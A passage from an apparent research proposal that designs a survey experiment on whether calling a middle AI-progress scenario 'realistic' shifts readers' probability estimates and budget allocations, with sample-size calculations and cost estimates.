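Readers would divide 100 percent among the scenarios according to their own beliefs and report what they think the forecasters believe. They would also divide £10 million among three measures, one of which helps only in the severe scenario. The budget would show whether the label affects decisions as well as percentages. Half the readers should do the budget first, to test whether the order of the questions matters.

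The number of readers depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. In the first section's invented example, moving five points from the severe scenario to the middle one cuts the expected loss from $36 billion to $26.5 billion, so an effect of five points would be important. Suppose individual answers have a standard deviation of 20 points. The number needed in each of two groups is then:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² ÷ 5² ≈ 251

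The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent. The 0.84 gives the experiment an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of five points (its power).

With four groups of 250, the comparison between the two names uses all 1,000 readers, 500 for each name, and could detect a difference of about 3.5 points. Testing whether the name has more effect when the scenario is printed in the middle would take more readers. To detect a five-point difference between the name's effects in the two positions, each group would need about 500 readers, or 2,000 in all.

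The assumed standard deviation may be too low, since the spread of economists' answers about moderate AI progress in Karger and colleagues' survey suggests about 24 points for a middle scenario. With that spread, each of the two groups would need roughly 370 readers. The budget question should call for an amount rather than a yes or no, because with 250 people per group, a yes-or-no question could reliably detect only differences of at least 12 or 13 percentage points.

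This design may underestimate the effect in real reports, which seldom state probabilities as clearly. A second version could tell every reader that the authors take no view on likelihood. If "realistic" shifted readers' judgments only in the second version, authors could keep the word and print the probabilities. If it shifted judgments in both versions, authors should drop the word.

The experiment changes where the middle scenario appears on the page but not its rank in severity. To change its rank too, researchers could replace the mild scenario with one worse than the severe one, which would make the middle scenario the mildest of the three without changing its text. They would have to tell readers that they had picked the set at random. They would also have to ask everyone for the probability of one fixed event, such as a widespread failure, because the percentages for two different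 sets aren't comparable.

Online volunteers may respond differently from officials, who know more and have to defend their budgets, so a positive result would need a smaller follow-up with people who do this work. The first experiment would still be cheap, since Derbyshire and colleagues paid participants £3 each for about 20 minutes. At that rate, 1,000 readers would cost £3,000, plus the recruitment platform's fees.
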